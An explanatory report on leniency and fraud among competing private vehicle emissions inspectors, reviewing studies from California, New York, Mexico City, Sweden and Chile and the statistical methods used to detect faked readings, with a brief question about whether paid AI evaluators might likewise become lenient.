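# Leniency and fraud among competing private vehicle emissions inspectors, and the lesson for paid AI evaluators

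## How private emissions inspection works and why owners want a pass

A vehicle emissions inspection is a periodic test of whether a car or truck already in use pollutes more than the law permits. New vehicles must meet emissions limits too, but their emission controls deteriorate with age. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains to motorists in *Vehicle Emissions Inspection & Maintenance (I/M)* that inspection is meant to find the vehicles that have come to pollute too much and get them repaired. Governments enforce the test by tying it to the right to drive. An owner whose vehicle does not pass cannot renew its registration or, in some places, get the windscreen sticker that police look for.

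In many countries, the government licenses private garages or test centres to inspect vehicles. The owner picks one and pays it, and the inspector decides whether the vehicle passes. Economists studying this arrangement in California, New York, Mexico City, Sweden and Chile found signs in all five places that inspectors pass vehicles that should fail. Most of them attribute the problem to competition for customers.

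### One inspection, step by step

*Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2012) describes how test centres in Mexico City inspected vehicles in 2003. Every vehicle needed a pass twice a year, and its owner had a two-month window to get each one. On arrival, the owner paid the fee. An employee typed the plate number, model year, make, number of cylinders, mileage and owner's address into a computer from the registration card and the odometer. One or two technicians checked the vehicle for obvious faults in the engine or tailpipe. They then drove it onto a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the vehicle stays put, and connected a probe to the tailpipe.

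The instrument measures hydrocarbons, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide at 24 and 40 kilometres per hour. It also measures oxygen to check for tampering with the engine's combustion. The vehicle must stay under the limits at both speeds. The computer takes the exhaust readings straight from the instrument, so nobody can type them in, and the technician does not see them until the certificate prints. If the vehicle passes, staff paste a sticker on the windscreen. If it fails, the owner can try again as often as the two-month window allows. Driving without a valid sticker risks a fine, and the fines for missing or ignoring the test ran from 850 to 3,500 pesos (79 to 325 US dollars).

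New York's tailpipe test was more forgiving, judging by the description in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012). The instrument measured each pollutant over a four-minute run and over the last 150 seconds of that run, and the vehicle had to be under the limit on only one of the two measurements. If it failed, the inspector could repeat the test. After a second failure, the owner had to have the vehicle repaired and could then take it to any station for a retest. An owner who had spent more than $450 on repairs and still could not get a pass received a one-year exemption.

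For newer vehicles, the tailpipe probe has largely been replaced by onboard diagnostics, the vehicle's own computer system for detecting emissions faults. When the system finds a fault, it lights the "check engine" lamp and stores a trouble code, which the inspector reads by connecting a cable. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) note in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that this takes less time than a tailpipe test, costs less and can catch a fault before it becomes severe. After a failed vehicle is repaired, it needs about 50 miles of driving before the computer is ready for another reading. California still gives models from 1976 to 1999 a tailpipe-focused inspection. These models account for about 1.3 million tests a year, against 8.9 million for newer ones, according to the *I/M Jurisdiction Report*, a register of American inspection programmes.

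The plug-in test also leaves the inspector less to decide. In Vermont, the equipment determines whether a vehicle passes. *Vermont's Inspection, Maintenance Program, and Emissions Inspections Handout* (Ritzer, 2026) reports that 16 per cent of vehicles failed when the electronic system arrived and 4 per cent fail today, and attributes the drop to owners making repairs before they come in. That may well be right, but the failure rate would also drop if stations had learned to cheat the test. Connecticut has still added fraud detection and video of the testing bay, even though nearly every test there uses onboard diagnostics.

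### Three parties, and who breathes the exhaust

Bennett and colleagues apply a standard economic model of supervision to New York. The state wants clean air but cannot check every vehicle itself, so it appoints the testing station to supervise the vehicle owner. The known weakness of this arrangement is that the station and the owner can make a side deal that undermines the state's goal. In New York, the station gives a pass in return for years of future service and repair work. In Mexico City, the owner pays the technician a cash bribe.

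Owners want such a deal mostly because other people bear nearly all the harm from their cars' emissions. Carbon monoxide reduces the blood's ability to carry oxygen to the tissues. Hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react in sunlight to form ground-level ozone, which aggravates breathing problems, especially in children, and may permanently damage the lungs. Pierce and Snyder cite an official estimate that vehicle emissions caused between $29 billion and $530 billion in health damage in the United States in 2001. That range is too wide to be very useful, but even the low end is a large sum.

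The repair bill, on the other hand, is all the owner's. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, write the owner's stake as a single quantity, θ:

θ = (probability of failing a proper inspection) × (cost of the repair)

If a car has a 40 per cent chance of failing and a likely repair bill of $500, a station certain to pass it saves the owner $200 on average, before counting the second trip and any retest fee. θ does not include the damage to other people's lungs, and it is largest for old cars in poor condition. In Chile, vehicles more than ten years old make up as much as half of the fleet and produce over 80 per cent of its emissions, so leniency is worth most to the owners of the cars that inspection is supposed to catch.

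An accurate safety inspection is often useful to the owner, since drivers want to know about failing brakes. For emissions, however, Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, judges that the inspection and the repairs it leads to have little or no value to the owner. Owners prefer a pass because it frees them from a costly legal duty. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair, which polices that state's stations, reached much the same view from its enforcement cases. It wrote in 2011 that some stations build loyalty by "delivering to consumers what they want: a passing Smog Check result" ("Smog Check" is California's name for the inspection).

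The inspector's interest is less clear-cut. The station collects the test fee whatever the result. Passing the vehicle may bring the customer back next time, but failing it may bring in repair work now, if the station does repairs and the customer stays. Regulators want the result to depend only on the vehicle. According to Hubbard, California pursued this by building as much of the procedure as it could into the testing machines' software and by running covert audits, in which officials posing as customers brought in vehicles prepared to fail.

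### Honest discretion, leniency and fraud

Every procedure leaves some judgement to the inspector, and some of what inspectors do to help a car pass is proper. A catalytic converter does little when it is cold, so a car that has not warmed up can fail unfairly. Emissions also vary from one test to the next. Oliva cites work by Wenzel and colleagues on Phoenix, Arizona, which found that 8 per cent of cars that passed at the first attempt would fail an immediate retest. Among cars that failed once and then passed, the figure was 32 per cent. Because results vary this much, New York had good reason to allow a second test. It also let inspectors abort the first test up to twice, in case the machine malfunctioned or the inspector strayed from the prescribed engine speeds.

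An inspector can also use the same permissions to keep testing a car until it passes. Suppose a dirty car has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one run, and that the runs are independent. Its chance of passing at least once in three runs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. In New York, inspectors did not have to report aborted tests, and the machine showed them how close a car was to the limit before they had to report anything. An inspector could therefore stop a test that was going badly, adjust the car, and send the state the next run as if it were the first.

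*Leniency* is any conduct by an inspector that makes a vehicle more likely to pass than it would be under the official procedure, whether or not the conduct breaks the law. Examples include passing a doubtful hose in the visual check and testing a marginal car repeatedly, a practice that Pierce and Snyder call behaviour of questionable legality. The line between honest discretion and leniency is blurred because the same act, such as warming the engine, can fall on either side depending on why the inspector does it and how far it goes. *Fraud* is leniency that falsifies the test, which makes it easier to define, though not necessarily easier to catch.

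The best-known form of fraud is substitute testing, in which the inspector records a clean vehicle's exhaust readings under a dirty vehicle's registration. American writers call it clean piping. In Mexico City the clean vehicle is called an *auto madrina*, or donor car, and may belong to another customer whose car has just passed. The method works because exhaust readings can't be entered by hand, but somebody has to type in which vehicle is on the rollers.

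Inspectors can also test the right car but falsify the reading by diverting some of the exhaust, shifting the probe, or temporarily altering the engine or fuel without fixing the underlying fault. Some inspectors skip the test altogether. Over the past ten years, Chile's transport ministry has cancelled three operators' concessions because they issued certificates to vehicles they had never inspected.

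Cheating usually needs the inspector's help, so research on polluting cars that pass inspection is mostly about inspectors. An owner with mechanical skill could try some of these tricks alone before coming in, but New York's inspectors have to check for tampering, and altering a modern computerised engine's combustion by hand can seriously damage it.

### Why governments delegate, and how many do

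Although private inspectors are open to this kind of pressure, American states have justified using them by citing better service, lower cost and more choice for motorists, Bennett and colleagues report, and critics were already warning about fraud when the debate began in the 1970s. Sweden had similar reasons for ending a partly state-owned monopoly in July 2010. Habte (2018), in *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, lists the aims as shorter journeys, lower prices, better service and longer opening hours. Sweden achieved some of these aims. The number of stations grew from about 190 to 422 in five years, and Habte values the better access at around 100 kronor for the average consumer. Denmark had begun a similar reform in 2005 and freed prices in 2007, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Danish motor vehicle inspection market* (2014).

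Competing private stations are more convenient because there are far more of them. California has 8,423 stations, each doing about 1,300 tests a year on average, while Phoenix, where one contractor runs the whole network, has 15, each doing nearly 87,000. There is no sign in the prices that competing stations are also cheaper for motorists. A Californian pays $62.45 on average plus a state certificate fee of $8.25, and a Phoenix driver pays $17 for an onboard diagnostics test. Wages, rents and test rules differ between the two places, so the price comparison is only rough.

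Pierce and Snyder's survey of state websites, published in 2012, found that 27 states licensed many private firms to inspect vehicles, 11 ran their own facilities, one did both and one gave a single private firm a monopoly. Those numbers are out of date. In September 2025 the EPA listed programmes in 28 states and the District of Columbia. New Hampshire's legislature ordered its programme to end in early 2026, News From The States reported, which leaves 27 states that test at all, many of them only in and around certain cities. But Bexar County, Texas, was due to begin testing on 1 November 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *These Texas counties still require emissions testing*.

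The *I/M Jurisdiction Report*, whose entries date from 2017 to 2026, shows who runs inspections in twelve of the 27, alphabetically from Arizona to Massachusetts. Six (California, Connecticut, Georgia, Louisiana, Maine and Massachusetts) have competition in the market, meaning that several inspectors serve the same area and owners choose among them. Colorado and Illinois run hybrids. Arizona, Indiana and Maryland each use a contractor, and Delaware is the only state that runs the stations itself. Private firms therefore have a large part in eleven of the twelve, but they compete for individual motorists in fewer. Barahona and colleagues write that most US states delegate inspection to competing private agents, but for emissions that can be true only of the states that still test.

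Most of the research covers five programmes, which differ in ways that affect inspectors' incentives. The main difference is whether a station may repair the vehicles it inspects (a test-and-repair station) or not (a test-only station). The table describes each programme as it stood when researchers studied it, except for the Californian price, which is recent.

| Programme | Who inspects | May they repair? | Who sets the price | Cost of a retest | Source |
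|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Independent garages, service stations, car dealers | Yes | The station; $62.45 on average, plus $8.25 to the state | Varies; free at some stations | Hubbard; *I/M Jurisdiction Report* |
| New York | Licensed private firms, mostly repair shops | Yes | The state | Free after a repair | Pierce and Snyder; Bennett and colleagues; Habte |
| Mexico City | 80 licensed centres, all but three private | Unclear | The environment ministry; 175 pesos ($16) in 2003 | Every second attempt free, otherwise the full fee | Oliva |
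| Sweden | Accredited firms, one of them state-owned | No | The firm | Set by the firm | Habte |
| Chile | Private holders of government concessions, usually for ten years | No | The winning bid in a public tender; $12 to $30 for a light vehicle | A small fee at most | Barahona and colleagues |

An AI developer can likewise pay a private commercial evaluator to test its model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Much of the harm from a wrong result would fall on people outside the contract. Will these evaluators become lenient, as vehicle inspectors have, and would the remedies that work on inspectors also work on them?

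## Measuring how many failing vehicles are passed

A station that passes 95 per cent of its customers may be lenient, or it may simply serve people with new cars. Its own records don't settle which. The usual way round this is to have somebody with no customer to please test a similar set of vehicles. If that tester fails a larger share than the stations do, the stations are probably passing vehicles that should fail, and the gap gives an estimate of how many:

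share of failing vehicles that stations pass = (independent failure rate − station failure rate) ÷ independent failure rate

The formula assumes that stations never fail a clean vehicle, since wrongful failures would offset some of the wrongful passes in the total. It also assumes that the two sets of vehicles were in the same condition when they reached the tester. Most disagreement over these estimates is about the second assumption.

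### California in 1992

*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard 1998) applied the method to California, where state officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year at the roadside. Drivers could not use a pass for their next registration and faced no penalty for a failure, and the officials had no repeat business to protect. Using data from 1992, Hubbard compared failure rates in these tests with those at private stations for vehicles with similar characteristics. Hubbard later summarized the result as showing that inspectors' behaviour at private stations cut the share of vehicles that failed from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent.

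Of 1,000 such vehicles, 400 should fail by the officials' standard, but the stations fail 200, so they pass half of the failing vehicles. Comparing the pass rates (60 per cent for the officials, 80 per cent for the stations) makes the problem look smaller, because most of the vehicles counted would pass by either standard.

If owners had 50 of the 400 vehicles repaired before inspection, only 350 should fail on arrival. The stations still fail 200, so they wrongly pass 150 of 350, or 43 per cent. The share would drop to a quarter only if owners had 133 of the 400 repaired beforehand, and to zero only if they had 200 repaired.

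Hubbard's gap did not appear among late-model vehicles inspected by new car dealers, where a warranty paid for emissions repairs. These vehicles failed about as often as they would have with the officials. If the gap arose only because the roadside test was harsher than the station test, these vehicles should have shown it too. The exception is weaker evidence against the early-repair explanation, because owners whose repairs are free after a failure have little reason to arrange them before the test.

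### Repairs, wear and variable readings

Early repairs can open a gap even if they are poor. Hubbard cites research suggesting that owners have vehicles fixed so that they are "clean for a day", and a car that is clean only on the day of its inspection will fail at the roadside even if the inspector tested it properly. Evidence from Phoenix also suggests that many repairs don't last. Wenzel and Brown (2001), in *Can More Frequent Testing Improve I/M Program Effectiveness?*, report that 40 per cent of the cars that failed and then passed in 1995 failed again at their next inspection two years later. *Evaluating the long-term effectiveness of the Phoenix IM240 program* (2001) reports that half of these repeat failures were for the same combination of pollutants as before, which suggests that the cars had been repaired poorly or not at all.

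A short-lived repair after a failed test, by contrast, raises both failure rates, because the car is dirty on the road and will normally still be dirty at its next inspection. Ordinary wear should narrow the gap, since a random roadside stop catches the average car partway through its inspection cycle, before it has deteriorated as much as it will have by the next inspection. In Phoenix, average emissions rose by between 12 and 26 per cent, depending on the pollutant, in the two years between inspections. With honest stations and no early repairs, the roadside failure rate should therefore be slightly lower than the stations' rate for first tests.

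Readings also vary from test to test, which complicates the measurement. Wenzel's Phoenix figures, given earlier (8 per cent of first-time passes and 32 per cent of second-attempt passes failing a retest), come from cars that returned for a new inspection well before it was due, often because the owner was about to sell. *Short-term emissions deterioration in the California and Phoenix I/M programs* (Wenzel, Singer and colleagues, 2004) puts the California equivalents at 5 and 20 per cent for retests within three months. Oliva gives the California figures as 6 and 20 per cent and describes the retests in both places as immediate, which slightly overstates how soon they took place.

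Variation between tests matters a great deal when officials retest only the cars a station passed, and much less when they compare overall failure rates. Imagine 1,000 identical cars, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing any given test. An honest station fails about 100 of them. Officials testing all 1,000 at the roadside would also fail about 100, so the two failure rates agree and the formula correctly gives zero. But if the officials test only the 900 cars that the station passed, about 90 will fail even though the station was honest. Finding that one in ten certified cars fails at the roadside is therefore weak evidence of leniency. Hubbard's comparison of overall failure rates is much less exposed to this problem. Variable readings would lower a station's failure rate only if the station tested cars repeatedly and reported the best result, and an inspector who does that to get a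 car through is being lenient.

Wenzel and colleagues use the Phoenix figures to argue that fraud does not explain quick repeat failures. The single contractor in Phoenix had no rivals to lose customers to, yet cars there failed their early retests even more often than cars in California. In their model, as many as 74 per cent of the cars that failed a first test in Phoenix passed the retest without repair because their emissions varied. The argument is good for repeat failures but weaker as a comparison of honesty in the two places, because California and Phoenix used different tailpipe tests. The National Academies' *Evaluating Vehicle Emissions I/M Programs* found no rigorous comparison of fraud under the two kinds of programme.

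### New York's tighter limits

Pierce and Snyder used a change in emissions limits to avoid comparing two sets of testers. On 1 April 2003, New York lowered its limits for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides and left the carbon monoxide limit unchanged. The change was largest for models from 1983 to 1990, whose hydrocarbon limit on the four-minute test, for example, fell from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile. Models from 1991 to 1995 faced a smaller change, and later models faced none.

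A car with a reading of 1.0 gram per mile could pass honestly on 31 March but not on 1 April. Pierce and Snyder took each car's first completed test of the year, from three months before the limits changed to three months after. They sorted the 212,802 tests of 1983–1990 models by which limits the readings met.

| Readings of 1983–1990 models | January to March 2003 | April to June 2003 |
|---|---|---|
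| Meet both the old and the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
| Meet only the old limits | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Meet neither | 14.7% | 15.0% |

If inspectors had gone on testing as before, the middle group would have stayed at around 14.5 per cent, and its cars would have begun to fail. The failure rate would have doubled, from 14.7 to about 29 per cent, but it rose only to 20.9 per cent. The middle group lost 8.6 percentage points, 59 per cent of its original size, and the cleanest group gained 8.3. After allowing for the type of car, its mileage and trends over time, Pierce and Snyder still find a shift of about 9 points. They report that more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed anyway.

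The timing makes this design strong, because neither the wear on cars nor the variability of their readings falls overnight. Owners could have had their cars repaired early in response to the new limits, but the effect would have appeared gradually, as owners booked appointments and garages ordered parts, whereas the shift was already present in the first hours of business on 1 April. Owners also had little reason to pay for repairs in advance, since a retest after a repair was free. Older models' share of daily inspections hardly changed around the deadline, so their owners did not rush to be tested under the old limits. Models from 1996 onwards, whose limits stayed the same, had a pass rate of 97.9 per cent both before and after the change.

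A garage with common parts in stock might have properly repaired a few cars on the spot, but it's hard to believe that it repaired more than half of them this way from the first morning.

It is less certain how inspectors passed failing vehicles. Aborted tests went unreported, which gave them the opportunity. Pierce and Snyder suspect that in many cases inspectors tested a cleaner car instead, because the extra passes included many very low readings. Warming up the engine or shifting the probe would more likely have brought a car just under the limit. But the tests were not directly observed, so the estimate is better read as a measure of leniency in general than of fraud.

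The estimate also covers only cars whose emissions lay between the two limits. If an inspector had been faking clean readings for a very dirty car all along, that car would appear in the top row of the table in both periods and would not affect the result. Pierce and Snyder think there were many such cars. Roadside sensor readings in other states show that the dirtiest 5 per cent of vehicles produce half of all emissions, and New York's official readings do not show emissions that concentrated. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares different states.

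The 9-point shift applies to the 1983–1990 models, which made up about a fifth of the pre-change tests that Pierce and Snyder examined. Their closing calculation of the health costs treats the shift as 9 per cent of the whole fleet, which is too high.

Bennett and colleagues combine the American and Mexican studies to say that inspectors fraudulently pass between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should fail, but this range mixes different quantities. Hubbard's estimate of one half refers to all failing vehicles in California, whereas Pierce and Snyder's estimate refers to cars that a new rule had just put at risk. Oliva's main figure for Mexico City, from a statistical analysis of test records, is that at least 9.6 per cent of old-car owners paid a bribe. Both American estimates also include leniency that may have been legal.

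### Sending in a car that should fail

A covert audit leaves little doubt about the vehicle's condition, because the auditors already know that it emits too much. Regulators use these audits mainly to catch and punish individual stations, but the results also provide a second measure of how common cheating is.

A covert programme in Salt Lake City in 2001 found nearly 10 per cent of stations openly testing one car in place of another, which Pierce and Snyder cite as support for their own findings. Oliva recounts that in Mexico City the following year, newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly chosen test centres. Six of the centres sold them a pass for a "tip" of 5 to 40 US dollars.

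The two results differ so much partly because they count different things. The Salt Lake City figure covers only one blatant trick, so it misses any station that uses a subtler one instead. A station that cheats for regular customers may also turn down a stranger, so this kind of audit tends to give a lower bound on cheating. The Mexican reporters were paying for a pass and counted any method that produced one.

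Six of the seven centres tested were corrupt, but seven is a very small sample. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of corrupt centres runs from about 42 per cent to over 99 per cent. Even the low end is too high for corruption to be limited to a few centres. Oliva's statistical test of the 2003 records also suggests that corruption was widespread, flagging 63 of the city's 80 centres.

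Neither audit measures how many failing vehicles are passed. If a tenth of stations cheat for one customer in fifty, the effect on air quality is negligible, but it could be very large if those stations specialise in dirty cars and attract them from all over the city. To find out, a regulator needs to test vehicles as well as stations. Massachusetts retested cars that private stations had already inspected and measured substantially higher emissions than the stations had reported.

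### California's gap today

California still runs its roadside survey, on a much larger scale than in Hubbard's day. Highway patrol officers direct vehicles at random to an inspection area, and state staff give each one a shortened test if the driver agrees. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) uses about 25,000 such tests from 2024 and 2025 for its main comparison. It covers petrol vehicles from model year 2000 onwards, which get the plug-in test.

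Stations inspected 19 million of these newer vehicles over the two years and failed about 1.3 million, or 7 per cent. The failure rate at the roadside was 14 or 15 per cent (the Bureau uses both figures). Using 15 per cent, the Bureau calculates that the stations should have failed another 1.5 million vehicles. That is slightly more than half of all the vehicles that should have failed, so the raw comparison gives almost the same result as Hubbard's did for 1992, despite the new technology. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025) gives a higher failure rate of 8.51 per cent for first tests, but that figure covers vehicles of all ages.

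The gap is much wider for old vehicles. Among eight-year-old vehicles, about 4 per cent fail at stations and 5 per cent at the roadside, compared with 15 and 34 per cent among 25-year-old vehicles. This would fit with owners seeking leniency when they have the most to gain, but owners of old cars also have the most reason to get repairs done just before the test.

The gap between the roadside and station failure rates has narrowed. After adjustment for vehicle age, the roadside rate fell from 19 per cent in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2025, while the stations' rate stayed about the same. The Bureau presents this as evidence of gradual improvement, which seems fair, but most of the improvement had happened by 2022–23, when the roadside rate was already 14 per cent.

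The Bureau attributes 3 points of the gap to repairs before the inspection rather than to misconduct. Many garages offer a cheap or free preliminary check, and the failure rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent over the three months before an owner's deadline. The Bureau estimates from this pattern that owners had about 580,000 vehicles repaired in time to avoid a failure. It calls the estimate conservative because some owners get a warning light fixed whenever it comes on. But the pattern could partly reflect leniency, if owners are more inclined to look for a lenient station as their deadline approaches.

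The Bureau attributes another 2 points to differences in mileage, region and whether the vehicle's computer was ready for the test. It concludes that fraud accounts for "about five percent" of vehicles. That would be right if the gap were 10 points, but by the Bureau's own figures it is 7 or 8. Subtracting the 5 points the Bureau attributes to other causes leaves 2 or 3 for fraud. But the published roadside rate already includes corrections for vehicle age and computer readiness, so some of the 2 points may be double-counted. If all of them are, 4 or 5 points remain.

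A range of 2 to 5 points corresponds to between 380,000 and 950,000 vehicles over the two years. Stations failed 7 per cent of vehicles, so they would have passed between 22 and 42 per cent of the failing vehicles they inspected. Some of those passes will have been due to incompetence or legal leniency rather than fraud.

Refusals may also make the roadside rate too low. Some 12,000 owners refused the test, and owners who suspect a fault presumably refuse more often. The Bureau describes the refusals as close to 40 per cent of those directed to the test, but if 35,000 vehicles were tested, the share would be about a quarter. The Bureau found that the vehicles whose owners refused were almost three years older on average than those tested, but otherwise broadly similar. It concluded that refusals do not distort the results much.

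A bigger problem with the same comparison is that the roadside sample includes too few vehicles last inspected at stations whose licence the state suspended or revoked. They made up only 3.5 per cent of the vehicles tested at the roadside, against 12.9 per cent of all inspected vehicles. These vehicles fail at the roadside about 14 percentage points more often, and the adjustments the Bureau describes do not correct for their shortage. Weighting them correctly would raise the roadside failure rate by roughly 1.3 points, if the whole difference is due to the stations and not to the age of the cars they attract.

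Some of this uncertainty is fixable. The survey recommendations in *2026 Smog Check Performance Report and United States Environmental Protection Agency Report* (Gee, 2026) include getting more drivers to take part, shortening the time between the station's test and the roadside one, and auditing repair orders. Repair orders would be especially useful because they could replace the guess about early repairs with a count. The Bureau plans to analyze the time between tests in its 2028 report.

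## Finding faked readings in test records

Retesting cars at the roadside takes staff and equipment, and many drivers refuse. If testing machines report to a central computer, the regulator can look for fraud more cheaply by searching the test records. Some kinds of fraud leave patterns in the readings that honest testing would hardly ever produce.

Oliva looked for faked readings in Mexico City's test records. The environment ministry's network pooled the records of all 80 centres, and the 2003 data cover every test and retest of 1.6 million vehicles. The ministry's rules called for close supervision. Centres had to buy approved machines and software, submit to unannounced inspections and make video from their premises public. The ministry still worried about cheating, mainly by tampering with engines. In 2002 it began checking additional gases to catch tampering, and signs of it in the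 records declined. By 2003, according to mechanics and other anecdotal evidence, most cheats used a donor car instead.

### Different cars, same exhaust

Two readings of one car usually resemble each other more than readings of two different cars. When a technician uses a customer's clean car as a donor, that car's own result enters the records first. A few minutes later, a similar result from the same lane is recorded for the briber's car.

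This table shows invented test results from one morning in one inspection lane. The "expected" column gives a typical reading, in parts per million (ppm), for a car of that age and engine size.

| Time | Model year | Cylinders | Nitrogen oxides, expected | Nitrogen oxides, recorded | Hydrocarbons, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | 1994 | 4 | 800 | 940 | 88 |
| 10:14 | 2001 | 4 | 250 | 160 | 21 |
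| 10:18 | 1986 | 8 | 1,400 | 150 | 23 |
| 10:22 | 1989 | 6 | 1,200 | 170 | 20 |
| 10:35 | 1992 | 4 | 900 | 710 | 64 |
| 10:47 | 1997 | 4 | 500 | 380 | 35 |

A reading of 150 from the 1986 car proves little by itself, since some owners look after their old cars. But the 1986 and 1989 cars both match the 2001 car on both pollutants, and their tests started four minutes apart. The 2001 car was probably the donor, and the next two owners probably paid. Oliva prints real records with similar runs, in which cars of very different ages and engine sizes match closely on every pollutant.

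To search for such runs systematically, she estimated this equation for each centre:

r(t) = γ × r(t−1) + b × x(t) + v(t)

Here r(t) is the reading in one test slot, r(t−1) is the previous reading in the same lane, x(t) is everything else known about the car and the test, and v(t) is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient γ measures how much the previous car's reading helps to predict this one's, once x(t) has accounted for the car's own characteristics. It should be zero at an honest centre and will be positive if technicians keep reusing readings.

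If one record in ten copied the record before it, and the donor cars were chosen at random, γ would be about 0.1. Real donors are all clean cars, so γ can't be converted directly into a number of bribes.

She ran the equation for the four measured gases at once and tested whether all four values of γ were zero. She drew the same number of tests from every centre, so a busy centre was no more likely to be caught than a quiet one.

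### What could make honest readings correlate

Honest centres could also produce a correlation if similar cars tend to arrive together. A company might send in five poorly maintained vans, or a household might bring both its cars on a Saturday. One lane's machine might also read slightly high. Most of Oliva's method is aimed at removing such effects.

She controls for the car's brand, engine size, age, mileage and type of service, and for the time of day and the week. She adjusts for each lane separately to account for differences in calibration. She also controls for the readings in neighbouring lanes just before and after each test. Every centre has several lanes, so staff will usually spread cars that arrive together across them. A batch of dirty vans should therefore affect the neighbouring lanes' readings too.

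Even with these controls, the method needs three assumptions:

- The briber's test comes directly after the donor's, in the same lane, or after another briber's test that used the same donor.
- Whatever makes a car dirtier or cleaner than its characteristics predict is unrelated to whatever does so for the car before it.
- That unexplained part is also unrelated to the previous car's age, size and other recorded characteristics.

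The second assumption is the weakest. It would fail if staff regularly sent cars with a shared but unrecorded trait to the same lane. This could happen if a fleet customer had a favourite technician, but it would have to happen at a great many centres to explain the results.

The first assumption affects what the test can catch. If a technician keeps his own clean car on the premises, its readings never appear under its own registration. Using it in place of a single briber's car would therefore leave no matching pair, but using it for two bribers in a row would, and groups of consecutive cheats were common in the records.

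### Sixty-three centres out of eighty

Oliva used this test to flag 63 of the 80 centres at the 5 per cent significance level. If all 80 had been honest and the test's assumptions held, about four would have been flagged by chance.

Next, she compared the real order of the tests with shuffled orders. For each pair of consecutive tests, she combined the differences in all eight readings (four gases at two speeds) into a single distance. She then shuffled the tests from the same centre and the same part of the same day, and measured the distances again. Shuffling should make no difference if cars arrive in no particular order, but if a centre is using donor cars, the real sequence will contain more near-identical neighbours than the shuffled ones.

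By this method, 75 of the 80 centres cheated. An appendix to the 2012 version of the study gives the figure as all 80, which is inconsistent with the main text. The lower count of 63 seems safer to quote. Shuffling accounts for a centre testing dirtier cars on some days than others, but five neglected vans arriving in a row would look just like fraud.

Three further checks support the donor-car explanation, and one of them uses the time between tests. Repeat tests of the same car should follow each other sooner, because nobody has to disconnect one car and drive the next onto the rollers. The correlation was stronger between tests up to 5 minutes apart than between tests 15 to 20 minutes apart.

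Donor cars should also weaken the link between a car's age and its recorded emissions, because many of the readings would come from another car. Oliva sorted the centres into ten groups by the strength of the evidence that they cheated. Newer cars had lower readings in every group, but the difference was largest where the evidence was weakest and shrank as the evidence grew stronger. This check would also detect other kinds of fraud. If the apparently honest centres had been faking readings in another way, age would have predicted emissions badly there too.

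Finally, she repeated the comparison using air temperature instead of model year. Temperature affects a reading regardless of which car is tested, so swapping cars should not weaken the link between temperature and readings, and it did not.

With enough records, the statistical test can detect a centre that takes only a few bribes a day, but it can't show how many owners paid or which ones.

### Estimating a bribe nobody recorded

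To estimate how many owners paid, and how much, Oliva built a model of their choices. Before each attempt, an owner can test honestly, pay the technician for a certain pass, or let the deadline go by and risk a fine. The costs are:

bribing = time + fee + bribe

testing honestly = time + fee + (chance of failing × expected cost of the next round)

missing the deadline = fine, discounted for delay and for the chance of never paying it

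The fee was $16 on odd-numbered attempts and nothing on even-numbered ones. Owners in the model choose whichever option costs them least, with some random variation for factors missing from the records, such as a busy week.

Take an owner whose car has a 30 per cent chance of passing. She pays $16 for the first attempt, and reaches the third, where she pays again, only if she fails twice, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. Her expected fees from testing honestly until she passes are therefore

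16 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 16 ÷ 0.51 = $31.37

With a $20 bribe, she pays $36 in total and passes on the first attempt. Without the bribe, she pays $4.63 less on average but needs an average of 3.33 attempts. The bribe is the better deal if she values her time at more than about $2 per attempt.

She could also try honestly once and bribe the technician only if she fails. Because the retest is free, this costs 16 + 0.7 × 20 = $30 and takes 1.7 attempts on average. It beats retesting honestly until she passes, however little she values her time, and it beats bribing at once if she values the time an attempt takes at less than about $8.60. A bribe is worth most at the free retest, because failing it means paying another $16 to continue.

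By contrast, honest testing for a car with a 75 per cent chance of passing takes an average of 1.33 attempts and costs about $17 in fees, so the owner would have to value avoiding an attempt at nearly $57 before bribing made sense. Bribery should therefore be concentrated among the dirtiest cars.

Oliva uses the model to infer the size of the bribe from failure rates. Suppose a group of cars has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so that 60 per cent should fail their first test. If only 45 per cent do, a quarter of the owners must have paid a bribe. That could be because bribes are cheap or because owners value their time highly, and the failure rate on the first test isn't enough to tell which. But the retest has a different price, and owners' responses to a known price difference of $16 show how they weigh money against time. With failure rates for both attempts, Oliva could solve for both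 the size of the bribe and the value of owners' time.

She estimated the model on a random sample of 17,659 vehicles from the second half of 2003. These were older cars, whose owners could not earn an exemption from the city's ban on driving one day a week. The estimated bribe was 193 pesos, or about $18, which she rounds to $20. This is well within the range newspapers reported. She also estimated the time cost of an attempt at 106 to 151 pesos (about $10 to $14), though not very precisely.

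According to the model, 9.6 per cent of these owners paid a bribe, at the first attempt or after failing once. Oliva's final version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2015, keeps the 9.6 per cent and the $20.

### How firm is the 9.6 per cent?

The estimate depends on each car's chance of passing an honest test. Oliva calculated this from the tenth of centres with the least evidence of cheating and applied it to similar cars elsewhere. She calls 9.6 per cent a lower bound because owners of dirty cars may seek out corrupt centres, leaving the honest centres with cars that are unusually clean for their age. She would then overestimate the honest pass rate and underestimate the number of bribes. When she used the next two tenths of centres as the benchmark, the estimate rose to 14 per cent.

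However, the 2012 version reports that older, larger-engined and higher-mileage cars were slightly more common at the low-cheating centres. If the unrecorded differences between cars followed the same pattern, 9.6 per cent could be too high. That statement may be a slip, since she draws the opposite conclusion from it.

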